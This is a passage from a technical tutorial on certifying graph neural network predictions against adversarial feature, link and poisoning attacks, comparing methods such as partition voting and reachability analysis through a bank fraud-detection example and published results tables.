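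In these counts, the attacker can choose a different attack for each node. The 250 vulnerable accounts might need 250 different attacks, so an attacker with a single budget for the whole graph could probably change far fewer labels. Chen and colleagues call resistance to one shared attack collective robustness, and derive it from the results for single nodes.

### When more computation helps

A node can be undecided because the default dual weights are poor, and searching for better weights can then produce a certificate. In tests by Zügner and Günnemann, using the default weights instead of searching lowered the average budget they could certify by 0.54 changes on Cora-ML, 0.18 on CiteSeer and 2.3 on PubMed. They consider the difference negligible, but the average on PubMed was only about 5.8 changes for a normally trained network, so the search seems worth running on undecided nodes there.

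Better weights would not help account E, because 1.5 is the best limit that the relaxed network allows. Exact verification can decide whether E is robust by treating positive and negative inputs to each unit separately. With two units, this gives four linear cases. The outputs add up to at most 1 in all four, so the margin is at least 0.2 and E is robust.

Exact verification leaves no node undecided if it finishes, but every unit that needs splitting can double the number of cases. Zügner and Günnemann used a network with one hidden layer of 32 units per node. A node with six neighbours then depends on 7 × 32 = 224 hidden units, so there may be as many as 2²²⁴ cases. Good solvers eliminate most cases without examining them, but their running time is hard to predict. The bank could set a time limit and use exact verification only for undecided accounts.

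A stronger search may also find a successful attack on an undecided node, which would show that the node is vulnerable. If the search finds none, the node remains undecided.

A vulnerable node can be certified only by changing the network, so Zügner and Günnemann retrain the GCN with a penalty whenever a node's lower bound falls below a target. Under the worst attack, the target corresponds to a probability of 90% for the correct class of a labelled node and 60% for the predicted class of an unlabelled node. The penalty stops once a node reaches its target, so training doesn't make the network ever more certain of predictions that may be wrong. After retraining, some previously vulnerable nodes received certificates, with almost no loss of accuracy.

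### Exact answers for changed links

For networks that spread scores by random walks, such as the model of Bojchevski and Günnemann, an exact answer doesn't require splitting the problem into cases. A node's margin is a weighted average of the scores that all nodes get from their own features, and the weights depend on how often a walk from that node visits each other node. The attacker adds or removes links to steer the walk towards nodes that favour a different class.

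If the only limit is on how many links can change at each node, the algorithm can choose the most damaging changes at each node separately. It calculates how much each possible change would help the attacker, makes the best ones, and repeats until nothing improves. For a given pair of classes, the resulting graph is the worst case for every node at once, so a network with seven classes needs at most 49 runs to certify every node. Each node is then classed as robust or vulnerable, unless its margin is exactly zero.

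The weakness of this threat model is that it limits the changes to each account but not the total. With 10,000 accounts and a budget of one link per account, the attacker could change 10,000 links at once. A limit on the total is more realistic but makes the problem NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm solves every large case in reasonable time. Bojchevski and Günnemann then use a relaxation, which can again leave some nodes undecided.

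### Numerical features and features on links

Switching a feature on or off is a poor model of small errors in numbers such as an account's turnover. Payments also have features of their own, such as their amounts. Reachability analysis handles such cases by calculating all the outputs that a network can produce from a given range of inputs. Tumlin, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Based Formal Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Node and Edge Features*, describe the possible feature tables as

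X = C + α₁B₁ + … + α_mB_m,

where C is the recorded table, each B is a direction in which it may vary, and linear constraints limit the coefficients α. A second set of this kind describes the features of the links.

Averaging over neighbours and multiplying by trained weights transform C and every B exactly. Where a ReLU input can be positive or negative, the method solves two linear programs to find its range and then relaxes the ReLU. Keeping the coefficients makes the bounds tighter. Suppose a feature can vary by 0.1 in either direction, and the next layer adds two values, one that rises with the feature and one that falls by the same amount. The changes cancel because both values use the same α. A method that stored only separate ranges would allow the sum to vary by 0.2.

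If all the calculated outputs meet the safety requirement, the network is safe for the whole range of inputs. If some do not, the case is undecided, because the relaxation may have added outputs that the network never produces.

Tumlin and colleagues tested the method on models of power grids with 24, 39 and 118 buses, the points where lines, generators and loads connect. They also tested it on two benchmarks for classifying small protein graphs, where it gave guarantees for larger input changes than CORA did. CORA is an existing verification tool, unrelated to the Cora citation network. The power-flow models used GINE layers, which include link features in each message, and the team reports the first guarantees for such layers when node and link features vary together.

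A bank could use the same approach to check whether a label would stay the same if every payment amount had a 5% error. For a single label, the relevant size is that of the receptive field, which for a busy account may be far larger than a grid with 118 buses. The links are fixed, so the guarantee does not cover new payments.

### Voting with separately trained models

All of these certificates take the trained network as given. Poisoning changes the network itself, so a proof has to cover every network that training on altered data could produce. LabelCert, an exact method from 2025, does this for changed training labels. It uses a mathematical description of networks with infinitely wide layers to express the effects of all the labels in a single optimisation problem. Gosch and colleagues say in one passage that the method is limited to 100 to 200 training labels, and in another that it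 is limited to 20 to 40 with two classes. The Cora-ML task in their experiments has 843 training labels and seven classes.

Partition voting avoids analysing the training process. It originated in image classification, and Gosch and colleagues adapted it to graphs:

1. Use a hash function to assign each training label to one of k parts. A hash turns an input into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same input. Here the input is the node's features.
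2. Train one GNN on each part, using a procedure that always gives the same network for the same data.
3. Give each node the label that most of the k networks predict.

One changed label affects only one part, so it can change at most one vote. The same holds for links if the hash divides links between the parts instead. In both cases the features must be trustworthy, because they determine which part each item goes to.

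Let n_c be the number of votes for the winning class c. If the class with the lower number wins ties, the certified radius is

r = ⌊ ( n_c − max over c′ ≠ c of ( n_c′ + 1[c′ < c] ) ) / 2 ⌋.

The term 1[c′ < c] is 1 if the rival wins ties and 0 otherwise, and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The formula divides by 2 because each poisoned part can move a vote from the winner to the rival.

Suppose 80 networks vote on an account, with 50 votes for "legitimate", 20 for "fraudulent" and 10 for "mule". If "legitimate" wins ties, the radius is (50 − 20)/2 = 15. After 15 changes the vote could be 35 to 35, and the label would stay the same. If "fraudulent" wins ties, the radius is (50 − 21)/2 = 14.5, rounded down to 14. After 14 changes the vote is at worst 36 to 34, but a 15th change could tie the vote and change the label.

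The bank counts every vote, so this certificate has no error probability and no statistical abstention. It applies to the whole group of networks, not to a GNN trained on all the data. It also cannot prove that a node is vulnerable, because the formula assumes that every poisoned part votes for the strongest rival, which a real attacker may be unable to arrange. Gosch and colleagues found that links designed to mislead a single GCN did little harm to the group. This is weak evidence of extra safety, since the attack was not designed for a group.

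### Why sparse graphs need invented data

The radius cannot exceed half the number of parts, so strong guarantees need many parts. A standard image benchmark with 50,000 training images has 50 images per part when divided into 1,000 parts. Cora-ML has seven classes and 843 training labels, so dividing the labels into 80 parts leaves only about ten per part. With this split, a group of GCNs had an accuracy of about 40%, compared with 79% for a GCN trained on all the labels.

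Dividing links causes a similar problem. Splitting the links of Cora-ML into 800 parts leaves each part with about ten links among 2,810 papers. Nearly every paper is then isolated, and the GNN does no better than the baseline that ignores links.

ST-GPA, which Gosch and colleagues presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, adds invented labels or links to each part before the final training. For labels, it first spreads the few known labels along the graph's links. In each round, a node's new class scores are 0.9 times a weighted sum of its neighbours' scores plus 0.1 times its own known label, if it has one. ST-GPA then gives pseudo-labels to the 50 highest-scoring nodes in each class. A GNN trains on the enlarged set, and its most confident predictions provide further pseudo-labels. Label spreading comes first because it requires no training, and ten labels are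 too few to train a useful GNN.

For links, ST-GPA first trains a GNN on the sparse part. It then adds pseudo-edges between pairs of nodes that the GNN most confidently places in the same class, and trains a second GNN on the resulting graph. It may add up to 20 times as many links as the original graph contains, or about 160,000 for Cora-ML. The large number is meant to dilute the effect of wrong links between classes.

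The proof still holds because ST-GPA works on each part separately. One poisoned label may produce many wrong pseudo-labels, but they all stay in the same part, so together they can change only one vote.

Pseudo-labels and pseudo-edges generally restored accuracy to between 70% and 80%. Defending against link attacks sometimes has little possible benefit over ignoring links. On Cora-ML, an ordinary GCN was 78.8% accurate and a network that uses only features was 74.0% accurate, while on CiteSeer the features-only network was more accurate. A bank should make this comparison before it pays to train hundreds of networks.

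ST-GPA also depends on homophily. In artificial graphs, it began to help when about 60% of links joined nodes of the same class, and it worked well when more than 70% did. If fraudsters deal mainly with honest customers, spreading labels along payments would produce wrong pseudo-labels. Protecting labels and links together is harder still, because each part then has few labels and few links. On the smaller citation networks, this limited the number of parts to about ten, and the guarantees barely covered a single change.

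The running time grows in proportion to the number of parts. At the reported 6.4 seconds per part, 80 label parts for Cora-ML take about nine minutes on one older graphics card. For links, 800 parts at 1.9 seconds each take about 25 minutes, even when there are only as many pseudo-edges as original links. The same number of parts would take about two hours on PubMed. The networks can train in parallel, and once they have voted, computing each node's certificate takes only simple arithmetic.

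### Attackers who add or alter whole accounts

ST-GPA's threat model excludes attackers who open new accounts or change the records of existing ones. *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2025) allows the attacker to add and delete nodes and links and to change node features in the training graph. Its method, PGNNCert, assumes the training labels are correct. It hashes node identifiers because the attacker may change node features.

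PGNNCert has two versions. The edge-centric version puts each link in one part, so an altered node counts as one change for each of its links. The node-centric version replaces every link with two one-way links and puts all of a node's outgoing links in the same part. An altered node then counts once, however many links it has. An altered link counts twice, because its two directions may be in different parts. With the 50 to 20 vote above and a radius of 15, the versions protect against different attacks:

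| Attack on the training graph | Edge-centric count | Node-centric count |
|---|---|---|
| 10 changed links | 10, covered | 20, not covered |
| 1 new account with 40 links | 40, not covered | 1, covered |
| 5 new accounts with 3 links each | 15, covered | 5, covered |

The node-centric version suits a bank better if fraudsters can open an account and make any number of payments from it.

Gosch and colleagues object that the protection against changed features does not work for node classification, because every part contains all the nodes. The objection seems right for labelled accounts. Their features help train every network, so rewriting one record could affect all the votes. It also seems right for the account being classified, whose features every network uses. Other accounts influence the vote only through their outgoing links, so the node-centric count looks sound for them. Gosch and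 colleagues also found that PGNNCert had lower certified accuracy against changed links than a network that ignores links.

Li and colleagues use 50 parts for node classification, which limits the radius to 25. They say the method's main limitation is having to train and run one network per part.

### Choosing a certificate

The type of attack narrows the choice most, followed by the kind of network and the available computing time. In the table, K is the number of classes.

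| What the attacker may change | Certificate | Networks covered | Main computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary features, after training | Dual bound and trial attack | GCNs and similar networks with ReLU | About K runs on each node's receptive field |
| Binary features, for nodes still undecided | Exact verification by cases | Small networks with ReLU | Can double with each unit that needs splitting |
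| Numerical features of nodes and links, after training | Reachability analysis | GCN and GINE | Two linear programs for each ReLU that needs relaxing |
| Links, with a limit per node only | Exact search for the worst graph | Networks that spread scores by random walks | At most K² runs for the whole graph |
| Links, with a limit on the total | Relaxed search, some nodes undecided | Networks that spread scores by random walks | A larger optimisation problem that grows with the number of fragile links |
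| Links or features, after training | Random votes | Any GNN | Thousands of copies of the graph, shared by all nodes |
| Training labels | ST-GPA with pseudo-labels | Any GNN, on graphs with homophily | About three rounds of training per part |
| Links in the training graph | ST-GPA with pseudo-edges | Any GNN, on graphs with homophily | Two rounds of training per part, often with hundreds of parts |
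| New accounts in the training graph | PGNNCert, node-centric | Message-passing GNNs | One network per part |

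## How much of a graph remains certifiable

The share of a graph that a defender can certify depends mainly on what the attacker may change. On the Cora-ML citation network alone, published figures range from 14% to 91%. In the table below, the two results for changed features come from Zügner and Günnemann, and the six for links changed after training come from Lai and colleagues. The PGNNCert result comes from Li and colleagues, and the ST-GPA result comes from Gosch and colleagues.

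| Graph | Method | Attack and budget | Accuracy without attack | Certified ratio | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | GCN, ordinary training | 12 changed features, after training | 83% | 54% | – |
| Cora-ML | GCN, robust training | 12 changed features, after training | 83% | 91% | – |
| Cora-ML | Random votes | 20 deleted links, after training | 78.1% | – | 48.8% |
| Cora-ML | Random votes with AuditVotes | 20 deleted links, after training | 81.1% | – | 66.7% |
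| Cora-ML | Random votes | 20 added links, after training | 14.0% | – | 14.0% |
| Cora-ML | Random votes with AuditVotes | 20 added links, after training | 75.2% | – | 71.3% |
| Cora-ML | Vote over 20 parts of the links, with AuditVotes | 7 changed links, after training | 77.0% | – | 74.2% |
| Amazon2M | Vote over 100 parts of the links | 20 changed links, after training | 84.2% | – | 83.4% |
| Cora-ML | PGNNCert, node-centric | 25 altered nodes or 12 changed links, in the training graph | 67.5% | – | 58.8% |
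| Cora-ML, two classes | ST-GPA | 5% of training labels flipped | – | – | 66.5% |

An average over these rows would be meaningless, because 12 words, 20 links and 25 nodes are not amounts of the same thing.

Statistical abstention can occur only with the random votes. A node without a label has no certificate, so it already lowers certified accuracy. Scholten and colleagues plot the abstained ratio separately for message interception. With their 3,000 copies, an error probability of 1% and seven classes, the classifier abstains if the two leading labels each have nearly half the votes and are less than about five percentage points apart. At the noise level used for accounts A, B and C, nodes with leads between about 5 and 28 points get a label but no certificate against one altered neighbour.

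### Changed features

The first certificates for GNNs, in 2019, showed how fragile these networks are after ordinary training. Zügner and Günnemann trained GCNs on three citation networks with labels for 10% of the papers, and assumed an attacker who could change 12 words in a paper's receptive field. On Cora-ML, 54% of the predictions had a certificate and about a quarter were vulnerable. About a fifth were undecided, so the true share of robust predictions was between 54% and about 75%. On CiteSeer, only 17% had a certificate and two-thirds were vulnerable, so the true share was between 17% and 33%.

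Loose bounds cannot explain these low figures, because at most 30% of nodes were undecided at any budget on any of the three networks, and the method found successful attacks on many of the rest. The budget was also small relative to the 2,879 possible words in each Cora-ML paper.

Robust training, which penalises a node whose worst-case margin is too small, changed the picture:

| Network | Training | Certified ratio at 12 changes | Average largest certified budget | Accuracy, labelled nodes | Accuracy, unlabelled nodes |
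|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | ordinary | 54% | 16.4 | 100% | 83% |
| Cora-ML | robust | 91% | 35.6 | 100% | 83% |
| CiteSeer | ordinary | 17% | 6.8 | 100% | 67% |
| CiteSeer | robust | 76% | 18.5 | 99% | 68% |
| PubMed | ordinary | 15% | 5.8 | 99% | 86% |
| PubMed | robust | 63% | 47.6 | 90% | 86% |

On PubMed, robust training lowered accuracy on the labelled papers from 99% to 90% but left accuracy on the unlabelled papers unchanged. The network had apparently been fitting the labelled papers too closely.

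Much of the gain on the two smaller networks came from applying the penalty to unlabelled nodes as well. With the penalty on labelled nodes only, the certified ratio was 74% on Cora-ML and 54% on CiteSeer. On PubMed it was 62%, almost the same as when unlabelled nodes were included.

Choosing between networks by their average certified budget can be misleading. Another robust training method, which rewards larger worst-case margins without limit, reached an average of 38.6 changes on Cora-ML, compared with 35.6 in the table. But it certified only 77% of nodes at 12 changes, compared with 91%, because it gave some nodes more protection than they needed and left others with too little. A bank that expects up to 12 changes should compare certified ratios at 12.

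It should also train for that budget. When Zügner and Günnemann trained three networks for different budgets, each had the highest certified ratio of the three at the budget it was trained for. Training for a larger budget lowers accuracy, though only modestly for new predictions. On CiteSeer, raising the training budget from 12 to 48 lowered accuracy from 99% to 87% on labelled papers and from 68% to 66% on unlabelled ones.

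These ratios include certificates for wrong labels. On Cora-ML, the robust GCN labels about 85% of all papers correctly (all of the labelled tenth and 83% of the rest), yet it has certificates for 91%. At least 6% of the papers must therefore have a certificate for a wrong label. Certified accuracy is highest if every correct prediction has a certificate, and lowest if every wrong one does:

- highest: 85%
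- lowest: 91% − 15% = 76%

The same calculation for CiteSeer gives a much wider range, from 47% to 71%. A certified ratio of 76% there could mean that fewer than half of the papers have a label that is both correct and certified.

The tests were also transductive, so a system that memorised its first predictions would have scored 100%. The 91% therefore measures how stable the GCN is, and a bank cannot use it to estimate how well the GCN would resist attacks on accounts that open later.

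### What a network achieves without links

Changing links cannot affect a network that uses only node features, so a link certificate is useful only if its certified accuracy is higher than that network's accuracy. Certified accuracy also cannot exceed the GNN's accuracy without an attack. A link certificate can therefore add at most the difference between the two networks' accuracies without an attack.

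Gosch and colleagues measured both accuracies on four citation networks, using 30% of the labels for training. APPNP is a GNN that spreads class scores along random walks.

| Network | Features only | GCN | APPNP | Most a certificate can add: GCN | Most a certificate can add: APPNP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 74.0% | 78.8% | 85.1% | 4.8 points | 11.1 points |
| CiteSeer | 70.4% | 67.5% | 72.3% | nothing | 1.9 points |
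| Cora | 67.8% | 76.2% | 83.4% | 8.4 points | 15.6 points |
| PubMed | 73.1% | 83.7% | 87.5% | 10.6 points | 14.4 points |

On CiteSeer, a certified accuracy of 70% against changed links would be slightly worse than the accuracy of a model that ignores the links. On Cora, it would be a small improvement. The possible improvement also depends on the GNN. On Cora-ML, it is more than twice as large for APPNP as for a GCN.

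The features-only accuracy depends on how many labels are available, so a fair comparison needs the same labels and the same test nodes.

### Links changed after training

Lai and colleagues tested inductively, training with 50 labelled papers per class and keeping the test papers out of the training graph so that no network could have memorised predictions for them. Each vote used 10,000 altered copies with an error probability of 0.1%.

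For deletion attacks, the noise removed 80% of the links in the copies and added none. For addition attacks, it removed 60% of the links and added 20% of all those absent from the original graph. The AuditVotes rows use the learned repair SimAug with the confidence filter. The figures are certified accuracies, except in the columns for zero changes, which give ordinary accuracy.

| Network | Method | 0 deletions | 20 deletions | 0 additions | 10 additions | 20 additions |
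|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | random votes | 78.1% | 48.8% | 14.0% | 14.0% | 14.0% |
| Cora-ML | with AuditVotes | 81.1% | 66.7% | 75.2% | 72.0% | 71.3% |
| CiteSeer | random votes | 70.0% | 51.7% | 14.7% | 14.7% | 14.7% |
| CiteSeer | with AuditVotes | 73.3% | 65.9% | 72.6% | 72.6% | 72.6% |
| PubMed | random votes | 78.8% | 58.7% | out of memory | out of memory | out of memory |
| PubMed | with AuditVotes | 80.0% | 66.9% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |

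The repair and the filter each help against deletions. On CiteSeer, certified accuracy at 20 deletions rose from 51.7% to 60.8% with the repair alone, 61.3% with the filter alone, and 65.9% with both. The learned repair is not always the best. On Cora-ML, the simplest repair, which counts the words two papers share, reached 69.0% with the filter.

For additions, the plain random vote labels only about one paper in seven correctly, but all of those correct labels are certified even at 20 additions. The noise probably overwhelms the GCN so that it gives nearly every paper the same label, which would make the certified ratio close to 100%.

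AuditVotes solves that problem, but its figures for additions are suspiciously flat. On CiteSeer and PubMed, 20 added links do not lower them. The strength of the vote may be the reason. A link that the attacker adds appears in 40% of the copies, while a link absent from the graph appears in 20%. With 20 added links, a copy of the attacked graph therefore contains about eight of them on average, and a copy of the clean graph about four. The noise hides such an attack poorly, so in the worst case a label needs about 98% of the votes to be certified.

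Most papers pass this test, although the links in the copies are almost entirely random. A copy of Cora-ML keeps about 3,200 real links and gains about 790,000 random ones. A label that wins 98% of the votes under these conditions can depend only slightly on the real links. Most of the information must come from the repair, which uses the features of two papers to estimate whether a link between them is plausible. After the repair, 92% of the links in Cora-ML join papers of the same class, compared with 85% in the original graph and 17% in the noisy copies.

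AuditVotes should therefore be compared with networks that ignore the observed links. In Gosch and colleagues' experiments, such networks reach accuracies of 74.0% on Cora-ML, 70.4% on CiteSeer and 73.1% on PubMed. At 20 additions, AuditVotes is lower on Cora-ML, slightly higher on CiteSeer and clearly higher on PubMed. The two teams used different labels and test papers, so this comparison is only rough. A stricter baseline would apply the same repair to a graph with no links. The GNN would then use a graph built from features alone, so no attack on links could affect it.

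The confidence filter can also do harm. With the simplest repair on CiteSeer, it reduced certified accuracy at 20 additions from 48.6% to 38.9%.

Lai and colleagues also applied the repair to GNNCert, which uses partition voting to protect against links changed after training. With 20 parts on Cora-ML, the repair raised ordinary accuracy from 68.3% to 77.0% and certified accuracy at seven changed links from 65.1% to 74.2%. The vote involves no sampling, but with 20 parts it cannot certify more than ten changes.

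### A graph with millions of nodes

Most of these results come from networks with a few thousand nodes. Amazon2M is much larger, with about 2.4 million Amazon products, 61.9 million links and 47 classes. On this graph, Lai and colleagues ran AGNNCert, an extension of GNNCert, with 100 parts:

| Changed links | 0 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified accuracy | 84.2% | 84.0% | 83.7% | 83.4% |

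The budget is tiny compared with the whole graph but large for a single product. The average product has about 51 links, so an attacker who targets one product could add or delete the equivalent of 40% of its links. A loss of less than one percentage point at that budget is a strong result and evidence that partition voting can work at this scale.

The 83.4% may depend less on the links than it seems. With 100 parts, each part has about 620,000 links for 2.4 million products, so the average product has about half a link. Most votes must then rely heavily on the product's own features, which would also explain why the votes agree so well. Measuring features-only accuracy on the same split would show how much of the 83.4% comes from the links.

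Gosch and colleagues tested their certificate for changed training labels on graphs as large as ogbn-arxiv, which has 169,343 papers in 40 classes. With 9,600 training labels, pseudo-labels again gave better certificates than plain partition voting. Their certificate for changed links did not scale to that graph because choosing pseudo-edges and training on them took too long.

### Poisoned training data

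PGNNCert loses little ordinary accuracy by dividing the graph. In Li and colleagues' main tests, which divided each graph into 50 parts, a vote of GCNs was 68% accurate on Cora-ML, compared with 73% for a single GCN. On CiteSeer and a network of Amazon computer products, the difference was at most one percentage point.

With 60 parts on Cora-ML, 58.8% of the test papers had a correct label that was guaranteed to survive a perturbation of size 25. Li and colleagues also attacked this version with Metattack, a standard poisoning attack. Accuracy fell from 67.5% before the attack to 66.1% after 40 changes to links and nodes. The worst-case accuracy at size 25 is therefore between 58.8% and 67.5%. It may well be near the lower end, since Metattack was not designed to defeat a vote over parts.

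In the tests by Gosch and colleagues, PGNNCert failed to match a features-only baseline against changed links. That baseline also weakens the main reason to choose the node-centric version, which is its defence against new accounts. In PGNNCert's threat model, the nodes that an attacker adds or deletes have no training labels. A features-only network learns only from labelled nodes, so these additions and deletions don't affect it. Its prediction for a node is also unaffected by changed features on other unlabelled nodes. Li and colleagues found that the node-centric version had better certified accuracy against injected nodes than three earlier defences, but all of these methods should also have to beat a network that ignores the graph.

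Flipped labels are different, because they can mislead a features-only network too. Gosch and colleagues compared ST-GPA with LabelCert, the exact method for very wide networks, on a two-class version of Cora-ML that LabelCert could handle:

| Method | Certified accuracy, 5% of labels flipped | Certified accuracy, 10% of labels flipped |
|---|---|---|
| ST-GPA | 66.5% ± 17.8 | 36.2% ± 1.4 |
| LabelCert | 68.7% ± 6.8 | 32.6% ± 2.0 |

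LabelCert is practical only with about 20 to 40 training labels, so 5% means one or two flipped labels. With so few labels, ST-GPA's result at 5% also varies widely between runs. The two methods therefore appear about equally good on this small task. For a bank with a few dozen investigated accounts, two or three more wrong labels could halve the certified accuracy.

More labels make it possible to certify against more changes. On the CIFAR-10 image benchmark, plain partition voting with 1,000 parts certifies 50% accuracy against 392 flipped labels. The same method fails on Cora-ML, where using 100 parts reduces ordinary accuracy, which is the upper limit on certified accuracy, to just over 20%. For changes to links, a vote of GCNs without pseudo-edges becomes less accurate than the features-only network at about 30 parts. Since the certified radius is at most half the number of parts, plain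 partition voting cannot usefully certify against more than about 15 changed links on Cora-ML.

### Which nodes stay certifiable

The best predictor of a node's robustness Zügner and Günnemann found was neighbourhood purity, the share of nodes within two links that the classifier puts in the same class as the node. On Cora-ML, nearly all nodes that could withstand 50 or more changed features had a purity of at least 80%.

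Under the toy averaging rule, suppose an account and its neighbours form a group of ten, and the account is labelled "fraudulent" when more than five of the ten features are 1. The label survives four changes if nine features are 0, but only one if six are 0. Pure neighbourhoods put the average far from the threshold, so an attacker needs more changes to cross it.

Under the toy rule, more neighbours also help. A group of 20 with 18 zeros has the same proportion of zeros as a group of ten with nine, but its label survives eight changes instead of four. On Cora-ML, however, papers with a medium number of links were the most robust. Zügner and Günnemann suggest that a paper with few links depends heavily on each neighbour, whereas one with many links gives the attacker more places to make changes. A real GCN has thousands of features with different weights, so a larger neighbourhood also gives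 the attacker a better choice of harmful changes. Purity may also contribute, if heavily cited papers attract links from several topics.

Labelled nodes were more robust on average than unlabelled ones, as expected, because training had pushed them towards their known classes. For a bank, the accounts investigators have already checked are therefore the easiest to certify, but certificates would be more useful for unchecked accounts.

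Certification also depends on distance from the attacker. In message interception, a label needs a smaller lead to be certified against more distant accounts, and none against accounts outside the node's receptive field. Results that include distant attackers can therefore look much better than results for neighbouring ones, so a certified ratio for node attacks means little without the attacker's distance.

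Sparsification, which removes weak links, has a similar effect, as Scholten and colleagues found on Cora-ML. In a busy payment network, dropping small or one-off payments might do the same, but a fraudster who knew the rule could make payments just large enough to be kept.

### When one attack has to serve for every node

All the figures so far allow a different attack for each node, but a real attacker has to choose one altered graph. A collective certificate gives an upper limit on how many predicted labels a single altered graph can change.

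In the line of five accounts, the features are 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, and the attacker may change one of them:

| Changed feature | Labels that change |
|---|---|
| Account 1, from 1 to 0 | accounts 1 and 2 |
| Account 2, from 1 to 0 | accounts 1 and 2 |
| Account 3, from 0 to 1 | account 3 |
| Account 4, from 0 to 1 | account 3 |
| Account 5, from 0 to 1 | none |

No single change affects more than two of the five labels, so the collective certificate guarantees that at least three (60%) stay the same. Separate certificates cover only accounts 4 and 5 (40%) and don't rule out the other three labels failing together.

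The difference is larger when the budget is two changes. Each of the five labels can then change under some attack, so the separate certified ratio is zero. But the worst attacks change only three labels, so at least two always stay the same. Changing the features of accounts 1 and 4 alters the labels of accounts 1, 2 and 3, and changing those of accounts 4 and 5 alters the labels of accounts 3, 4 and 5.

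A real graph has too many possible attacks to list. Schuchardt and colleagues introduced collective certificates for GNNs in 2021, using the fact that a change affects only the nodes whose receptive fields contain it. The idea is to combine the separate certificates in one optimisation problem. Let a_u be the number of changes the attacker makes at node u, Q the total budget, R(v) the receptive field of node v and r_v its certified radius. The number of labels that can fail is at most

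the largest possible number of nodes v with Σ (over u in R(v)) a_u > r_v, subject to Σ (over all u) a_u ≤ Q.

Suppose 1,000 accounts form 100 groups of ten with no links between groups. Every label can withstand three changed features in its own group, and the attacker can change 12 features in total. No account can be certified when tested separately, because the attacker could make all 12 changes in its group. But changing any label takes at least four feature changes in one group, so the attacker can change labels in at most three groups. Any single attack therefore leaves at least 970 of the 1,000 labels unchanged.

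The gain is much smaller when receptive fields overlap. For the line of five accounts with one change, the formula gives an upper limit of three failures, no better than the separate certificates. Account 2 lies in the receptive fields of accounts 1, 2 and 3, so the formula counts a change there as breaking all three labels. The exact search found only two failures because it took into account the direction of each change. In a GNN that spreads scores along random walks of any length, every receptive field can cover the whole connected graph, and the locality argument no longer helps.

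A 2024 method by Yuni Lai and others extends collective certificates to attacks that inject new nodes. According to Gosch and colleagues, the guarantee is probabilistic because it relies on randomised smoothing, and it does not cover flipped labels or changes to links between existing nodes.

A bank also cannot use a collective certificate to find out which labels are safe. If an attacker makes two changes to the line of five accounts, at least two labels always stay the same, but one attack preserves the labels of accounts 4 and 5 and another preserves those of accounts 1 and 2. The bank could use the guarantee to limit its total losses from an attack, but it needs an account's own certificate to decide whether to predict that account's label or abstain.

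## Deciding which nodes to answer when an attacker may be present

A confidence threshold reduces ordinary errors, but an attacker can manipulate the score. A certificate resists manipulation, but it may protect a wrong label. A bank that wants both kinds of protection can require every account to pass two tests. Let G̃ be the graph the bank observes, which may already have been attacked. The system answers for node v only if

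1. the prediction f_v(G̃) has a certificate at budget r, and
2. the confidence for v is at least t.

Otherwise it abstains.

### What the first test guarantees

Let G be the clean graph, which the bank never sees, and assume that the attacker made at most r changes to it. The proof takes three steps:

1. The certificate means that f_v(G′) = f_v(G̃) for every graph G′ in B_r(G̃).
2. Undoing at most r changes takes at most r changes, so G is in B_r(G̃).
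3. Therefore f_v(G̃) = f_v(G).

If an attack stays within the budget, any label the system returns is the one the classifier would have given on the clean graph, so the attack can't create a new wrong answer. The second test only withholds answers, so it doesn't affect this guarantee.

In the line of five accounts, account 2's label wrongly changes to "legitimate" when the owner of account 1 slows down the transfers. Changing one feature back would restore the correct label, so the new label has no certificate at budget 1 and the bank abstains.

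If the owners of accounts 1 and 2 both slow down, the wrong label is certified at budget 1, and the bank returns that label. The attack uses two changes, so the guarantee for one change doesn't apply. With r = 2, the bank would abstain.

A certificate at budget r protects some accounts against up to 2r changes. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, proved that two inputs at most 2r apart must have the same label if both have a certificate at r. This holds on graphs because a graph with half of the attacker's changes is within r of both the clean graph and the observed one. If an account has a certificate on both, it must get the same label on all three. So if an account had a certificate on the clean graph, an attack with up to 2r changes can make the bank abstain but can't make it return a different label. Account 2 had no certificate on the clean graph,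 which is why two changes were enough to change its label. The bank sees only the observed graph, so it can't tell which accounts have this extra protection.

### Undoing an attack reverses the budgets

With separate budgets for additions and deletions, the bank has to swap them in step 2, as with robust prediction sets. If the attacker can add up to r_a links and delete up to r_d, undoing the attack takes up to r_a deletions and r_d additions. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2025) calls the set of possible clean graphs the inverted ball. The certificate on the observed graph has to cover this set.

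In the earlier example of copies that only lose links, a vote share of 95% gave a certificate against one addition or four deletions. The right decision depends on what the fraudster may have done:

| Possible attack | Changes needed to undo it | Certificate covers them? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 4 added payments | up to 4 deletions | yes | answer |
| Up to 2 erased payments | up to 2 additions | no | abstain |

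A bank that forgot to swap the budgets would wrongly abstain in the first case and wrongly answer without a guarantee in the second. No swap is needed when the budget counts flipped features or hijacked accounts, because undoing the attack takes the same kind of change.

The proof also assumes that the same network f labels both graphs. If the attacker has poisoned the training data, the bank has a different network, f̃. An evasion certificate then proves that f̃_v(G̃) = f̃_v(G), but f̃_v(G) may differ from the label that a network trained on clean data would give. For example, if investigators have marked several fraudsters as legitimate, the network may learn that their behaviour is harmless. Its wrong labels for similar accounts could then have large certified radii.

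Partition voting can cover both attacks, with the attacker flipping training labels and later changing links, if the bank also certifies the separate networks against evasion. For example, 50 of 80 networks might vote "legitimate", with 44 of those votes certified against evasion. In the worst case, the other 36 networks would all have voted "fraudulent" on the clean graph, making the vote 44 to 36. If "legitimate" wins ties, the label can also withstand poisoning of four parts, which would make the vote 40 to 40. Without the evasion attack, the label could withstand poisoning of 15 parts if the runner-up had 20 votes.

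### A thousand accounts

In an invented example, a classifier labels 820 of 1,000 accounts correctly. At the required budget, 580 accounts have a certificate, and 520 of those have the correct label. The confidence test then removes 100 of the 580, 40 with wrong labels and 60 with correct ones.

| Rule | Answered | Correct | Wrong | Coverage | Accuracy of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer for every account | 1,000 | 820 | 180 | 100% | 82.0% |
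| Certificate only | 580 | 520 | 60 | 58% | 89.7% |
| Certificate and confidence | 480 | 460 | 20 | 48% | 95.8% |

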